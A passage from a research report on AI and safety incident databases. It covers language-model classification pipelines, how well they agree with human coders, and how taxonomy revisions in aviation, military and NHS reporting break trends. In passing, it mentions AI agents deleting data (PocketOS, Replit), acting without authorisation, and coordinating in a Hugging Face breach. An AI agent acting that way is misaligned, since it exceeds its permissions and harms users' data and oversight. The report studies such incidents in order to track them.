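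Hospitals have the same problem. The Swedish region of Västmanland collects about 13,000 incident reports a year. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 75,000 reports that more than 500 people had classified without a standard procedure. Expert pharmacists had systematically rechecked only 2,434 of them.

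### OECD AIM, from news story to record

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using the OECD's definitions.
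3. The same two models classify each article separately. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one, so two "hazard" articles outvote one "incident" article.
4. A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets. It writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as harm type, severity, country and the groups affected.
5. The system finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong with it. If none do, the event gets its own record.

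None of these steps includes a human check. The system writes the summary only once, when it adds the event, which probably explains why the PocketOS record mentions the data loss but not the recovery. It adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles may become separate events. Mengesha and colleagues think this probably inflates AIM's counts, because coverage of an incident can continue for months or years.

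Small error rates matter because so few of the events are relevant. The OECD says in one place that AIM keeps around ten events a day, and in another that it keeps 30. Suppose ten out of 1,000 events are genuine. If the models wrongly accept 1% of the other 990, about half of the new records will be false. Missed incidents are harder to find, because someone would have to read a sample of the discarded events.

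The OECD's description gives no error rates, but *RiskNet* (2026) reports them for a similar dataset built from news. Its first filter kept 95.6% of the articles that were relevant to AI. In a separate sample of 2,000, its next step found 97.2% of the articles about AI risks, and 95.5% of the articles it accepted were about AI risks. If both steps do as well in normal use, they will together miss about 7% of relevant articles. More than 4.5% of the accepted articles could be false records if genuine cases are rarer in the daily news than in the sample.

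### The MIT tracker

The MIT tracker starts with the AIID's reports, so human editors have already decided what counts as an incident. For each incident, the tool sends two requests to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The first contains the raw reports, and the model summarises them, lists the harms and assigns MIT's domain, subdomain and causal codes. The second contains only the list of harms, and the model rates their severity. Mylius separated the two requests because commentary in the news reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

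In early spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. In a more careful pilot in June 2026, MIT had two reviewers separately classify ten incidents using the same instructions as the model, then discuss their differences and agree on final labels. MIT compared eight models' classifications with those labels.

On severity, domain and causal codes, several models agreed with the final labels at least as closely as the two reviewers agreed with each other. The models did much worse on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the final labels less than chance would predict. MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the reviewers on every taxonomy.

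This is encouraging, but the reviewers' level of agreement was easy to match. Their weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31. MIT also compared the reviewers with each other before their discussion, but compared the models with the labels the reviewers agreed on afterwards. Each reviewer would probably have agreed better with those labels, having helped to choose them. MIT tested its instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. It plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside for checking.

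### Matching new reports to AIID incidents

AIID editors decide by hand whether a new report describes an incident already in the database. Russo and colleagues tested a program that could help. It converts the text of each report and incident into numbers that represent its meaning, then ranks the incidents by how close they are to the report. The program ranked the right incident in the top three for 98% of 475 test reports, compared with 58% for a standard word-matching method. When the program used only titles, the figure was 77%.

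Every test report belonged to an incident in the database, so the test did not show whether the program could recognise a new event. Some incident descriptions may also have drawn on the test reports, which would make matching easier. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the program in the editors' daily work. It still seems good enough to suggest matches, because an editor can quickly reject a bad one, whereas AIM makes the same kind of decision without an editor.

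### Tests in medicine and aviation

Krifors and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify 200 Swedish reports that two pharmacists had also classified. In 96% of cases, the model agreed with the pharmacists on whether the report concerned a medication error, but it agreed on the type of error, such as prescribing or dispensing, in only 76.5%. Its mistakes included treating the name of a sales catalogue as a drug.

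The 96% is hard to interpret without a correction for chance. Medication errors make up only 5–6% of the region's reports, so in an ordinary month a program that always answered "no" would be right about 94% of the time. The test sample probably had a different mix, since the researchers describe it as medication error reports. The 76.5% is more informative, because guessing correctly among eight types is much harder.

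The work on the instructions may be more useful to other databases than the final score. When the researchers showed the model examples from the existing archive, it matched the human codes only about half the time, because those codes were so inconsistent. Written rules raised agreement to about 75%. The final version also included the pharmacists' unwritten habits and a second prompt for criticising each answer. Much of the work went into deciding what the categories meant, which would have helped human coders too.

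Aviation researchers have mostly tested models on HFACS. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a prompt that leads a model through the pilot's unsafe acts and their preconditions in stages. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Liu and colleagues' dataset of American general aviation accidents. They tested it on about 100 accidents, and it had to choose from ten categories in the first two levels of HFACS.

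The model chose exactly the right set of codes for 4% of accidents before training and 18% after. After training, it got at least one code right for 88% of accidents. GPT-5-mini also reached 88% on that easier measure but matched the full set only 7% of the time. About half the codes the trained model assigned were correct, and it found about 69% of the codes it should have. It also invented codes that don't exist in HFACS, roughly one per answer judging by the penalties late in training, though a program can easily reject these.

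These were small or cheap models from 2025, so current ones would probably do better. More importantly, there is no human score to compare them with. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the task as manageable for human experts but did not test any, and earlier experiments with HFACS suggest that experts would often disagree. An exact match is also a strict standard, and the two people who coded incident responses for Popchanovska and colleagues usually failed to meet it.

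Models also seem weaker on some kinds of causes. *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2025) applied them to 215 accident reports and concluded that the models could not yet replace investigators, especially on social and communication factors.

### What agreement with humans can show

Three studies of AI incidents compared a model with human coders. Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify responses to incidents. Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to find incidents relevant to a question, such as how often self-driving vehicles injure people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM by risk type, who was harmed and which companies were involved.

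| Test | Human coders | Kappa, model and humans | Kappa, between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 2 | 0.84 and 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, self-driving injuries | 3 | 0.69 on average | 0.56 on average |
| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots | 4 | 0.81 on average | 0.68 on average |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1 | 0.92 | Not measurable |

In the first three rows, the model agreed with people more closely than the people agreed with each other. A model that was more accurate than the people would produce this pattern. If two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree with each other 68% of the time. A model that is always right will agree with each of them 80% of the time. But a model would also score well if it made the mistakes that people share. Popchanovska and colleagues accept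 that their figures don't prove the labels correct.

A model can score well overall and still do poorly on one part of the classification. In the self-driving test, people agreed well with each other on whether the specified kind of harm had occurred (0.80), but the model agreed with them much less (0.51). Mengesha and colleagues treat their test as a basic check because it had so few coders.

Errors can also enter before the coding starts. Popchanovska and colleagues' human coders worked from responses that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the articles. When Claude Opus 5.5 compared 375 extracted statements with the full articles, it judged 87% faithful. Most of the others had dropped a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim, which can make an allegation read as a fact. The errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English, which is a particular concern for a worldwide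 monitor like AIM.

Repeating the test on the same model measures its consistency, not its accuracy. In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer across three runs 94% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. That is a good reason to prefer Opus, but a program that gave every incident the same code would score 100%. Krifors and colleagues collect six answers per report and propose sending the report to a person if the answers split 3–3 or 4–2. This should catch many ambiguous reports, but it would miss those where the model misunderstands a rule in the same way all six times.

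The codes that people assign to reports are sometimes wrong. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, a model recoded reports to the US Food and Drug Administration without seeing the manufacturers' codes, because earlier studies had found that those codes were often wrong. When the model and the manufacturer disagree, someone has to read the report to find out who made the mistake.

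### When the coder changes

Replacing a classification model is like replacing every human coder on the same day. Suppose the old model assigns 20% of incidents to "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", and the new one would assign 26% of the same incidents to it. If the database switches models in June, its chart will show a 30% rise in that category, even though the category's name and definition haven't changed and AI systems are failing no more often.

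Allmendinger and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, code a tenth of the incidents with the same codebook. Over three runs, its kappa with Opus 5.5 was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.66–0.84 for the organisation that deployed the system. Switching between these models would therefore probably change counts by deployer more than counts by type of risk. Kappa doesn't measure how much the totals would change, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. To find that out, a database's operators would need to compare the two models' totals for each category.

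AIM used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024, when it switched to language models. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes one part of the older system, which scored the tone of each article from its first five sentences. The OECD is reclassifying the older records, but until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 mixes records classified by two different methods. Reclassifying also can't add events that the old system never collected.

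The MIT tracker's change was less visible. In April 2025, Mylius described the tool as using "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, which meant that the model classifying the reports could change whenever Anthropic released a new one. By June 2026, MIT listed the model as Sonnet 4 and was testing the newer Sonnet 4.6. MIT plans to reclassify the whole archive with one model and one set of instructions, which is better than using the new model only for new incidents. It should also keep the old codes so that users can see how much of any change in a trend came from the switch.

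### What to keep with each code

Each automated code should come with the exact model version, the date, the full instructions and the text given to the model. Mengesha and colleagues log the model version for every run. The text matters because a different selection of articles could lead to a different code. AIM gives its model three articles, while Popchanovska and colleagues used one per incident. These records also make it possible to repeat the coding if the model is still available.

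Individual codes are much easier to check when each comes with a supporting quotation. Allmendinger and colleagues had the model give a quotation and an explanation for every code, and Kumar and colleagues similarly require a quotation for each record in the Agent Incident Registry. For the PocketOS record, a quotation would show whether the code "lack of capability or robustness" was based on what the agent did or on a journalist's theory about why. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the article, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the code.

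Confidence ratings need checking too. A database could publish how often human coders rejected codes on which all six answers agreed. If the rejection rate were 2%, users could rely on unanimous answers for most purposes, but at 15% the rating would give false reassurance.

For that check, people must code a random sample of reports without seeing the model's answers. Kumar and colleagues' second reviewer could see the existing labels, so they rightly did not report agreement between the two. At least two people should code each sampled report, with a fresh sample drawn whenever the model or instructions change. The sample should also include some of the events that the program discarded, because otherwise nobody will know what kinds of incident it misses.

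## Changing the categories without losing the trend

Replacing the model that codes the reports can shift a database's totals even if the categories stay the same. Revising the categories can also shift the totals, and any scheme that lasts eventually has to revise its categories.

Sometimes a serious event shows that a definition is too narrow. In August 2006, a Comair regional jet crashed while taking off from a runway in Lexington, Kentucky, that was too short for it, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. *Aviation Safety*, Dillingham's (2008) testimony to Congress for its audit office, the GAO, gives the crash as an example of how serious a "surface incident" could be. The FAA had put it in that lesser class because its definition of a runway incursion required a collision hazard or a loss of the required separation when an aircraft was taking off or landing. Categories also change because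 coders can't tell two of them apart, because technology has changed, or because an organisation wants to use the same terms as everyone else.

Category drift, a change over time in what a category covers, can come from a formal revision or from a change in coders' habits. Suppose a hospital's coders take a course and start recording delays in surgery as incidents, when they used to treat them as the result of other incidents. Delays will seem to become more common, although nobody has edited the list of categories. An analyst can mark the date of a formal revision on a chart, but informal drift has no such date, so the only way to find it is to have current coders recode some old reports.

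### A wider definition of a runway incursion

On 1 October 2007, the first day of its 2008 fiscal year, the FAA adopted ICAO's definition of a runway incursion. The new definition covers any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway, whether or not anything else is nearby. It would probably have covered the Comair jet. It also covers a mower on an empty runway, which the FAA would previously have counted as a surface incident.

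The FAA also worked out how many incursions it would have counted under the old definition. This is dual coding, classifying the same events under both the old and new schemes for a period to compare the results. The table uses Dillingham's figures for the first three quarters of each fiscal year.

| What an analyst compares | 2007 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition in 2007, new definition in 2008 | 275 | 712 | +159% |
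| Old definition in both years | 275 | 293 | +7% |
| Serious incursions (categories A and B) | 17 | 19 | +12% |

The published total appeared to rise by 437 incursions, but 419 of those came from the new definition. (Dillingham's quarterly figures for 2008 under the old definition add up to 295 instead of 293, but the rise under that definition still rounds to 7%.) Without dual coding, an official could have mistakenly blamed the whole increase on careless pilots or dismissed it all as a change of definition. Because traffic had fallen by 3%, the rate per million takeoffs and landings under the old definition rose by 10%, to above its earlier peak in 2001.

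The change did not affect the serious categories. A narrow miss between two aircraft meets both the old and new definitions, so nearly all the extra events were minor. The FAA had set itself a limit on the rate of serious incursions, and it could use the same limit in 2008.

A year later, the FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009) did the reverse and estimated how many incursions there would have been in earlier years under the new definition. It put the total for fiscal 2007 at 892, compared with 1,009 in 2008, a rise of 13%. This differs from the 7% because it covers full years and includes the minor events. Both figures are reasonable, and both are far below the 173% rise found by comparing the original 2007 total of 370 with 1,009.

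The FAA could make these estimates because it had kept records of surface incidents as well as incursions. If it had thrown away the reports that fell outside the old definition, nobody could have counted them later. Operators of an AI database who want to be able to widen its definition should therefore keep the submissions they reject.

The new definition covered about 2.4 times as many events as the old one in each year from 2005 to 2008. This steady ratio suggests that old totals could be converted by multiplying them by 2.4, but the figures for the first three years are estimates, and the FAA's method may have made the ratio look steadier than it was. The ratio also works only for the national total. Applying it to serious incursions would more than double their count, which should not change under the new definition.

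Analysts can mix definitions even when they know about a change. Dillingham's ranking of airports by total incursions from 2001 to August 2008 uses the old definition for the first seven years and the new one for the last. Chicago O'Hare ranks first with 66 incursions and Los Angeles second with 64. Dillingham discloses the mixture in the notes, but a gap of two could easily come from a few minor events in the final year that only the new definition counts.

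### From HFACS 7.0 to 8.0

On 1 April 2023, the US Air Force moved from version 7.0 to version 8.0 of the American military's adaptation of HFACS, a set of human factors codes. *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April* (Mehringer, 2023) gives the aims as making the codes suit every occupation, standardising the language between services, and making the coding more reliable.

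The services' joint agreement, Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, comes with a summary of what happened to each code. The table gives an example of each kind of change, with a judgement of how it would affect a trend.

| Change | Example | Effect on the counts | Can an analyst convert old records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | "Violations" became "known deviations" | None, if investigators use the code as before | Yes |
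| Moved | Misreading an instrument went from the preconditions to the unsafe acts | Unsafe acts rise and preconditions fall | Yes |
| Merged | "Procedure not followed correctly" joined the code for checklists | The combined code is larger than either old one | Yes, if they count an accident with both old codes once |
| Archived | "Personality conflict with supervisor" | Falls to zero | No, because it has no successor |
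| Added | "Rank/position intimidation" | Starts from zero | Only by rereading the reports |
| Reinstated | "Physical overexertion", last used in version 6.02 | A gap while version 7.0 was in use | Only by rereading the reports |

Even renaming a code could change how often investigators use it. "Violation" sounds like an accusation, so some investigators may be more willing to record a colleague's action as a "known deviation".

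Analysts can easily reverse the move of a code, but they can also easily overlook it. The codes for misreading an instrument and misjudging a changing environment moved from the preconditions to the unsafe acts. An analyst who compares the four levels of HFACS over time would therefore see an apparent increase in pilot errors, even if pilots were making the same ones as before. Counts by level may be more reliable than counts by category, but they still need adjusting when a code moves between levels.

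The military's code for buying poorly designed equipment changed from OR004 in version 6.02 to OP007 in version 7.0, then back to OR004 in version 8.0. Someone who searched for OR004 across all three versions would miss the cases coded OP007 and could wrongly conclude that the problem had disappeared for about a decade.

Many of the changes respond to problems O'Connor and others had found. The working group merged two codes for bad decisions because they often caused "confusion and spirited debate", and it expected the merger to improve agreement between coders. It archived the code for personality conflicts because it wanted codes for problems a commander could correct. These are good reasons to revise the categories, even if doing so breaks some trends.

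The transition was less careful. The Air Force's accident database has no mapping between the old codes and the new ones, so an analyst has to search for each version separately and join the results by hand. The joint summary of changes helps, but it is a document for people to read and contains at least one inconsistency. It says in one place that code PC109 became PT102, which covers forgotten knowledge, but a chart near the end shows PC109 becoming PT103, which covers a lack of recent practice.

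The agreement also gave each service two years to switch, so combined figures for that period could mix accidents coded under the old and new versions. It didn't require anyone to code the same accidents under both. Doing so for a few hundred accidents would have shown how the totals changed and whether coders agreed more often when using the merged codes.

Changing which events are coded can also break a series. Burnham reported that the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015. The number of human factors recorded in ground accidents would have dropped as a result, even if people were making just as many mistakes.

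### England's change of system

England replaced its whole recording system, including the taxonomy, the form and the way reports arrived. NHS England published its last official statistics from the NRLS in October 2022, then paused publication until April 2025, when it resumed with data from LFPSE. The *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (NHS England, 2026) later filled the gap retrospectively.

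NHS England warned from the start, in its *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021), that LFPSE data are "not directly comparable to NRLS data" because the concepts and definitions have changed. The transition report shows the effect of ignoring this warning by comparing average monthly incidents in the NRLS up to September 2023, when most hospitals still used it, with those in LFPSE from July 2024, after every NHS trust had switched.

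| Physical harm | NRLS, monthly average | LFPSE, monthly average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

Recorded fatal incidents more than doubled, but NHS England considers a real increase in harm unlikely. It gives several possible explanations, including that hospitals used to check the harm grade before uploading a report to the NRLS, that staff are still learning the new system, and that they may now give less priority to recording minor incidents. The low threshold for a "fatal" grade could also matter, since it requires only "at least a slight possibility" that the incident contributed to the death.

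The small rise in harmless incidents may also be misleading. Nearly every NRLS record had a harm grade, but LFPSE incidents involving no patient generally have none, and the table leaves them out. Subtracting the table's LFPSE figures from the total number of incidents leaves about 18,400 ungraded incidents a month. If staff would have graded all of these as "no harm" in the NRLS, the rise in harmless incidents would be about 16% instead of 3%. So a seemingly administrative change, letting staff record that no patient was involved, could explain much of the apparent shift towards more serious harm.

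NHS England has not said how much each explanation contributed, and it may not be able to find out. The two systems ran side by side for three years, and most organisations seem to have kept sending reports to the NRLS after they joined LFPSE. But the reports have no common identifier, so nobody knows how often the two systems hold the same incident. The combined total for June 2024, the last month of the NRLS, was 288,405, the highest in the four years. Some of this is probably double counting, and some may come from hospitals clearing a backlog, since the typical delay in NRLS reports also rose in the system's last two months.

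Running two systems at once is therefore not the same as dual coding. NHS England could have asked 20 hospitals to enter every incident in both systems for three months, with the same reference number. That would have been tedious, but it would have shown how staff graded the same event in each system.

A smaller English count shows how to combine reports from two systems that share no common identifier. "Never Events" are serious incidents that hospitals should always be able to prevent, such as operating on the wrong side of a patient. Hospitals used to report them through a separate system, StEIS, but version 6 of the LFPSE taxonomy also lets them report directly to LFPSE. For April and May 2026, NHS England (2026) found 36 apparently valid events in StEIS and 30 in LFPSE. It treated two reports as duplicates if they came from the same organisation, described the same type of event, and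 had dates no more than a day apart. Removing five duplicates left 61 events.

The rule works because Never Events are rare, so two reports of a wrong-side operation at one hospital within a day very likely refer to the same operation. The rule would fail for falls, because a large hospital can have several in a day. Even for Never Events, comparing the 61 with an earlier year's total would be risky, because 25 of them appear only in LFPSE and nobody knows how many of those 25 would otherwise have been reported to StEIS.

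NHS England's principles recommend using percentages instead of raw numbers to study trends, because the amount of care changes from year to year. That is sensible while the definitions stay the same, but percentages can mislead when the definitions change. In the runway figures, serious incursions fell from 6.2% of the published total to 2.7%, even though their number rose from 17 to 19. The new definition had added minor events to the total, which made the runways look safer. The principles also recommend checking whether new recording requirements caused a change, and analysts should do that first.

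The new system has since had its own breaks in the trend. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) covers a period when versions 5 and 6 of the LFPSE taxonomy were both in use. Version 6 accounted for 18.3% of the incidents from NHS trusts and primary care, and 75 organisations used both versions. GP practices sent all their incidents under version 6, while acute hospitals sent only 14.2% of theirs, so any comparison between the two groups is partly a comparison between two versions of the form.

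NHS England deals with this by combining categories until the versions match. For example, it groups inpatient and community maternity services together. This makes the totals comparable, but readers can no longer tell whether problems are increasing on wards or in home visits. Combining categories is still better than publishing separate figures that depend on which version each hospital's software uses.

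Some NRLS categories have no equivalent in LFPSE. The NRLS had detailed incident types, including falls. In LFPSE, staff can tick "falls" in a field called "safety challenges", but that field is meant to flag records for existing national safety programmes, and most records are marked "none of the above". An analyst who joined the two counts of falls would be comparing an incident type with a flag.

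### How drug safety handles revisions

MedDRA, the vocabulary that drug companies and regulators use to code side effects, shows how a large scheme can change regularly without losing its old data. Its five levels range from specific terms, close to what a doctor or patient might write, to broad groups such as heart disorders. A permanent maintenance organisation publishes a new version every March and September. Subscribers can request changes, and the organisation's medical staff decide which to accept. Changes to the upper levels, which affect the most totals, appear only in the March release.

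MedDRA's maintainers never delete its most specific terms. If a term turns out to be ambiguous or out of date, they mark it "non-current". Coders should stop using it for new reports, but it stays in the vocabulary, so people can still find and interpret old reports that contain it.

The way MedDRA stores data is just as useful, because each report records the specific term and the software looks up the broader groups in whichever version the analyst chooses. If the maintainers move a type of rash to another group, the analyst can recount the whole archive under the new arrangement without anyone rereading a report. Each term also has a number that has no meaning, so the number stays the same when the term moves. The military's HFACS codes include letters for their category, so a code has to change when it moves to another category, as when OR004 became OP007 and later changed back.

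Trends can still break when MedDRA changes, because the same reports can produce different totals under two versions. Analysts therefore have to state which version they used. Adding a more specific term also doesn't sort the old reports that coders filed under a vaguer one. MedDRA has paying subscribers and full-time staff, which most AI incident databases lack. But even a small database could keep retired terms and identify each term by an arbitrary number, since both take almost no money or staff time.

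### Why AI taxonomies are harder to revise

The AIID hosts two successive editions of CSET's taxonomy. The first included an overall severity grade. The second, based on the 2023 harm framework, replaced it with separate questions about tangible and intangible harm. This was probably an improvement, but a severity grade doesn't show which kind of harm occurred, so converting the old grades into answers to the new questions requires going back to the reports.

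MIT has also revised its list of risks, which began with 23 subdomains and gained a 24th for risks from interactions between AI systems. The Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board, would be a candidate for it. Before the addition, coders would have had to classify such an incident elsewhere. The first incidents in the new subdomain may therefore look like a new phenomenon even if similar ones had been recorded under other subdomains.

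Categories based on technology go out of date fastest, as Sidhu and colleagues' example of a taxonomy from before the transformer shows. The kinds of harm to people change much more slowly. A wrongful arrest is the same harm now as in 2016, whatever kind of software misidentified the suspect. If a database records technology and harm in separate fields, it can revise its technology categories every year without changing its counts of wrongful arrests. Similarly, the FAA's counts of serious runway incursions remained comparable after it changed its definition, because the new definition did not alter what counted as a near collision.

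Partial coding causes a different kind of false trend. Each taxonomy has been applied to only part of the AIID, so the number of incidents with a given code depends partly on how many the annotators have coded. Suppose 100 incidents involved tangible harm in 2022 and 200 did in 2025, but annotators had coded 80% of the 2022 records and only 20% of the 2025 records. The database would show about 80 such incidents in 2022 and about 40 in 2025, so the number would seem to have halved when it had doubled.

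Dividing by the number of coded records would fix this example, but only if annotators chose the records at random. If they started with the most famous incidents, the coded incidents would probably be more harmful than the rest. Database maintainers who can't code every record should code a random sample from each year and publish its size. They can also code famous incidents outside the sample, as long as they leave those out of the trends.

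### A versioning rule

An AI incident database could adopt the following rule before it publishes its first trend:

1. Release changes to the categories once a year, on 1 January. If something new needs a category sooner, add it as a subdivision of an existing one, so that the larger total stays the same.
2. Store the taxonomy version and the coding date with every code. When someone recodes a record, keep the old code as well.
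3. Give each category a number with no meaning, and never delete or reuse it. Mark retired categories as closed to new records.
4. Publish a table, in a form that a program can read, showing whether each category was renamed, moved, merged, split, widened, narrowed, added or retired.
5. Before each release, code at least 300 randomly chosen recent records under both versions, or all of the past year's records if there are fewer. Publish both sets of totals.
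6. Choose two or three important counts, such as deaths and wrongful arrests, and keep their definitions fixed for at least ten years.
7. Mark a break on every chart where the old and new categories don't match, and never draw a continuous line across it.
8. Each year, have current coders recode 50 old records without seeing the earlier codes, to check for informal drift.

The fifth step takes the most work. At the speed of the Danish managers, coding a sample of 300 reports takes more than 20 hours. That sample is large enough for the larger categories. If 20% of the sampled reports fall in a category, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. The sample is too small for rare categories, so the staff would need to recode every report that might belong in one.

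The work is worthwhile because splitting a category can make a rise in incidents look like a fall. The PocketOS and Replit deletions are both under "lack of capability or robustness", and a database's editors might reasonably want a separate category for agents that take actions nobody authorised. Suppose the old category had 120 incidents in 2026 and would have had 150 in 2027, but the new category takes 60 of those. A chart of the old category would show a 25% fall, from 120 to 90, even though incidents under the original definition rose by 25%. Only someone who had coded the 2027 records under both versions, or added the two categories back together, would see the rise.

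Applying the 2027 split to earlier years could give misleading estimates. In 2027, 40% of the old category went to the new one, which suggests that perhaps 48 of the 120 incidents in 2026 belonged there too. The FAA's ratio of 2.4 doesn't show that this kind of estimate is safe for AI incidents, because airports change slowly, while companies may have given agents far more access between 2026 and 2027. If they did, the true number for 2026 could be much lower than 48, and the estimate would hide the increase that the new category was meant to reveal.

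AI incident databases should therefore use a language model to recode their old records where possible, and use the same model to code new ones. The model can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. An article from 2023 may not mention whether the user had authorised the agent's action, because the reporter had no reason to ask. The model should code that record as "unknown", and any reported trend in unauthorised actions should show how many records are coded that way each year.

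## Getting organisations to report and to use a common format

A scheme can have categories that every coder applies in the same way and still receive hardly any reports. When a hospital tells a national database about a near miss with an infusion pump, its staff spend time on the form and its lawyers worry about who will read it. Most of the patients who benefit are in other hospitals. A common format adds to the work, because someone has to translate the hospital's records into categories the hospital didn't choose. The first organisations to join also gain the least, since the database has few reports in it yet.

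### How ASRS earns its reports

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using ASRS, NASA's reporting scheme, in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay clear of some controlled airspace, so Accascina took it as clearance to enter and flew through a corner of the airspace. No harm resulted, but a misunderstood clearance also preceded the crash of TWA Flight 514, and ASRS exists to collect reports of such events.

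Accascina gives reasons for reporting the incident to NASA. NASA can't punish pilots and has no commercial stake in the outcome, and it protected the reporter's identity. Filing promptly also gave limited protection from a penalty for an unintentional violation.

That protection has exceptions. Under the FAA's policy, a pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or a licence suspension by showing that they sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA also must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA waives only the penalty and can still record the violation. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

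These exceptions make the bargain easier to defend, because a pilot can't use a report to escape the consequences of flying drunk. They also show that ASRS was designed to work alongside the compulsory system for reporting accidents, so it can concentrate on events that the authorities might otherwise never hear about. Pilots seem to trust the bargain, since ASRS receives about 100,000 reports a year, but we can't tell from that total which part of the bargain matters most to them.

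### The American programme that copied ASRS

Congress tried to create a similar system for hospitals in 2005. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act established Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), private bodies that analyse hospitals' incident reports under legal protection. PSOs can send data, without identifying details, to a national network of databases. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review of a Report on Strategies to Improve Patient Safety* (2021), Congress modelled the structure on ASRS.

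In 2019, the Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Patient Safety Organizations*, the first review of hospitals' participation in these organizations (PSOs). Investigators surveyed 600 hospitals and all the PSOs, and 79% of the hospitals and 90% of the PSOs replied. Over half of hospitals worked with a PSO, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent later incidents. But 31 of the 74 PSOs (42%) could not contribute to the national database because they did not use the Common Formats, the standard definitions and forms that it required.

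The format was only part of the problem. The other 43 PSOs were presumably able to contribute, but the National Academies' committee notes that the vast majority of the data came from only three. Even if all 31 had switched to the Common Formats, many of them might still have sent nothing. A hospital gets useful advice from its PSO whether or not the PSO passes on any data, so neither has much reason to pay for sending it.

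Hospitals that stayed out of the programme mostly said it duplicated their other safety work. Some were also unsure what the law protected. Courts had found that it did not cover certain information, so a hospital's lawyers could reasonably advise against sending a frank account of a mistake until they knew whether a patient's lawyer could obtain it. A pilot filing with NASA faces much less uncertainty, because the FAA's conditions fit on a page.

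The committee called the result a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Hospitals want to see benefits before they contribute, but the database can't produce many benefits until they do. The Inspector General recommended accepting data in other formats. The committee preferred to keep the Common Formats and make them easier to use, for example with tools that convert electronic patient records automatically. Accepting any format would bring in more data, but someone would have to make the data comparable afterwards. Requiring one format avoids that work but keeps the database small. Automatic conversion seems the better choice where the records contain the required information, because software would do work that nurses do now.

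AHRQ, which runs the programme, only partly agreed with the recommendation on formats, though the Inspector General marked it as implemented in April 2022. This did not fix the programme. A later review, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, concluded that it had "fallen short" as a means of national learning. The review identified four barriers:

- The programme was poorly aligned with other safety efforts, and definitions of harm varied too widely for anyone to combine events easily.
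- Hospitals were still uncertain about their legal protection, well over a decade after the Act.
- PSOs and hospitals had not meaningfully involved patients and families.
- The programme had made little use of newer technology, including AI, to get around the database's problems.

AHRQ accepted all four recommendations. By March 2026 it had carried out the two on involving patients and clarifying how submitted data is protected. The other two, on alignment and technology, bear most directly on the common format. They remained open, with updates due in March 2027.

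Many incidents never get as far as a PSO. The Inspector General's staff checked whether hospitals knew about harm events that the staff had already identified among Medicare patients. The hospitals had missed half of them, according to ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, and had not investigated all of the rest. WHO cites lower detection rates, of 7–15%. The American rate may be higher partly because it also counts events picked up by surveillance systems other than incident reports.

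In a 2012 study by the same office, the most common explanation for unreported events was that staff had not considered them reportable. The newer study recommends agreeing on definitions of harm and creating a common taxonomy of it, which suggests that this is still a problem. So a taxonomy can affect how many events staff report as well as how they sort them. For example, nurses who think of a pressure ulcer as an ordinary complication won't report it.

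A rough calculation shows how these losses compound. Suppose hospitals capture half of harm events, 59% of hospitals work with a PSO (the National Academies committee's figure), and 58% of PSOs can send data to the national database. If these proportions applied evenly and every PSO able to contribute sent all its data, at most 17% of harm events would reach the database.

### Compulsory connection and compulsory reporting

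In England, the NHS's standard contract requires trusts to record patient safety incidents in the national system, and suppliers have to build the system's fields into the software that hospitals already use. The switch to LFPSE made trends over time less reliable, but every trust switched. England therefore avoided the problem seen in the United States, where organisations could decline to use the national format.

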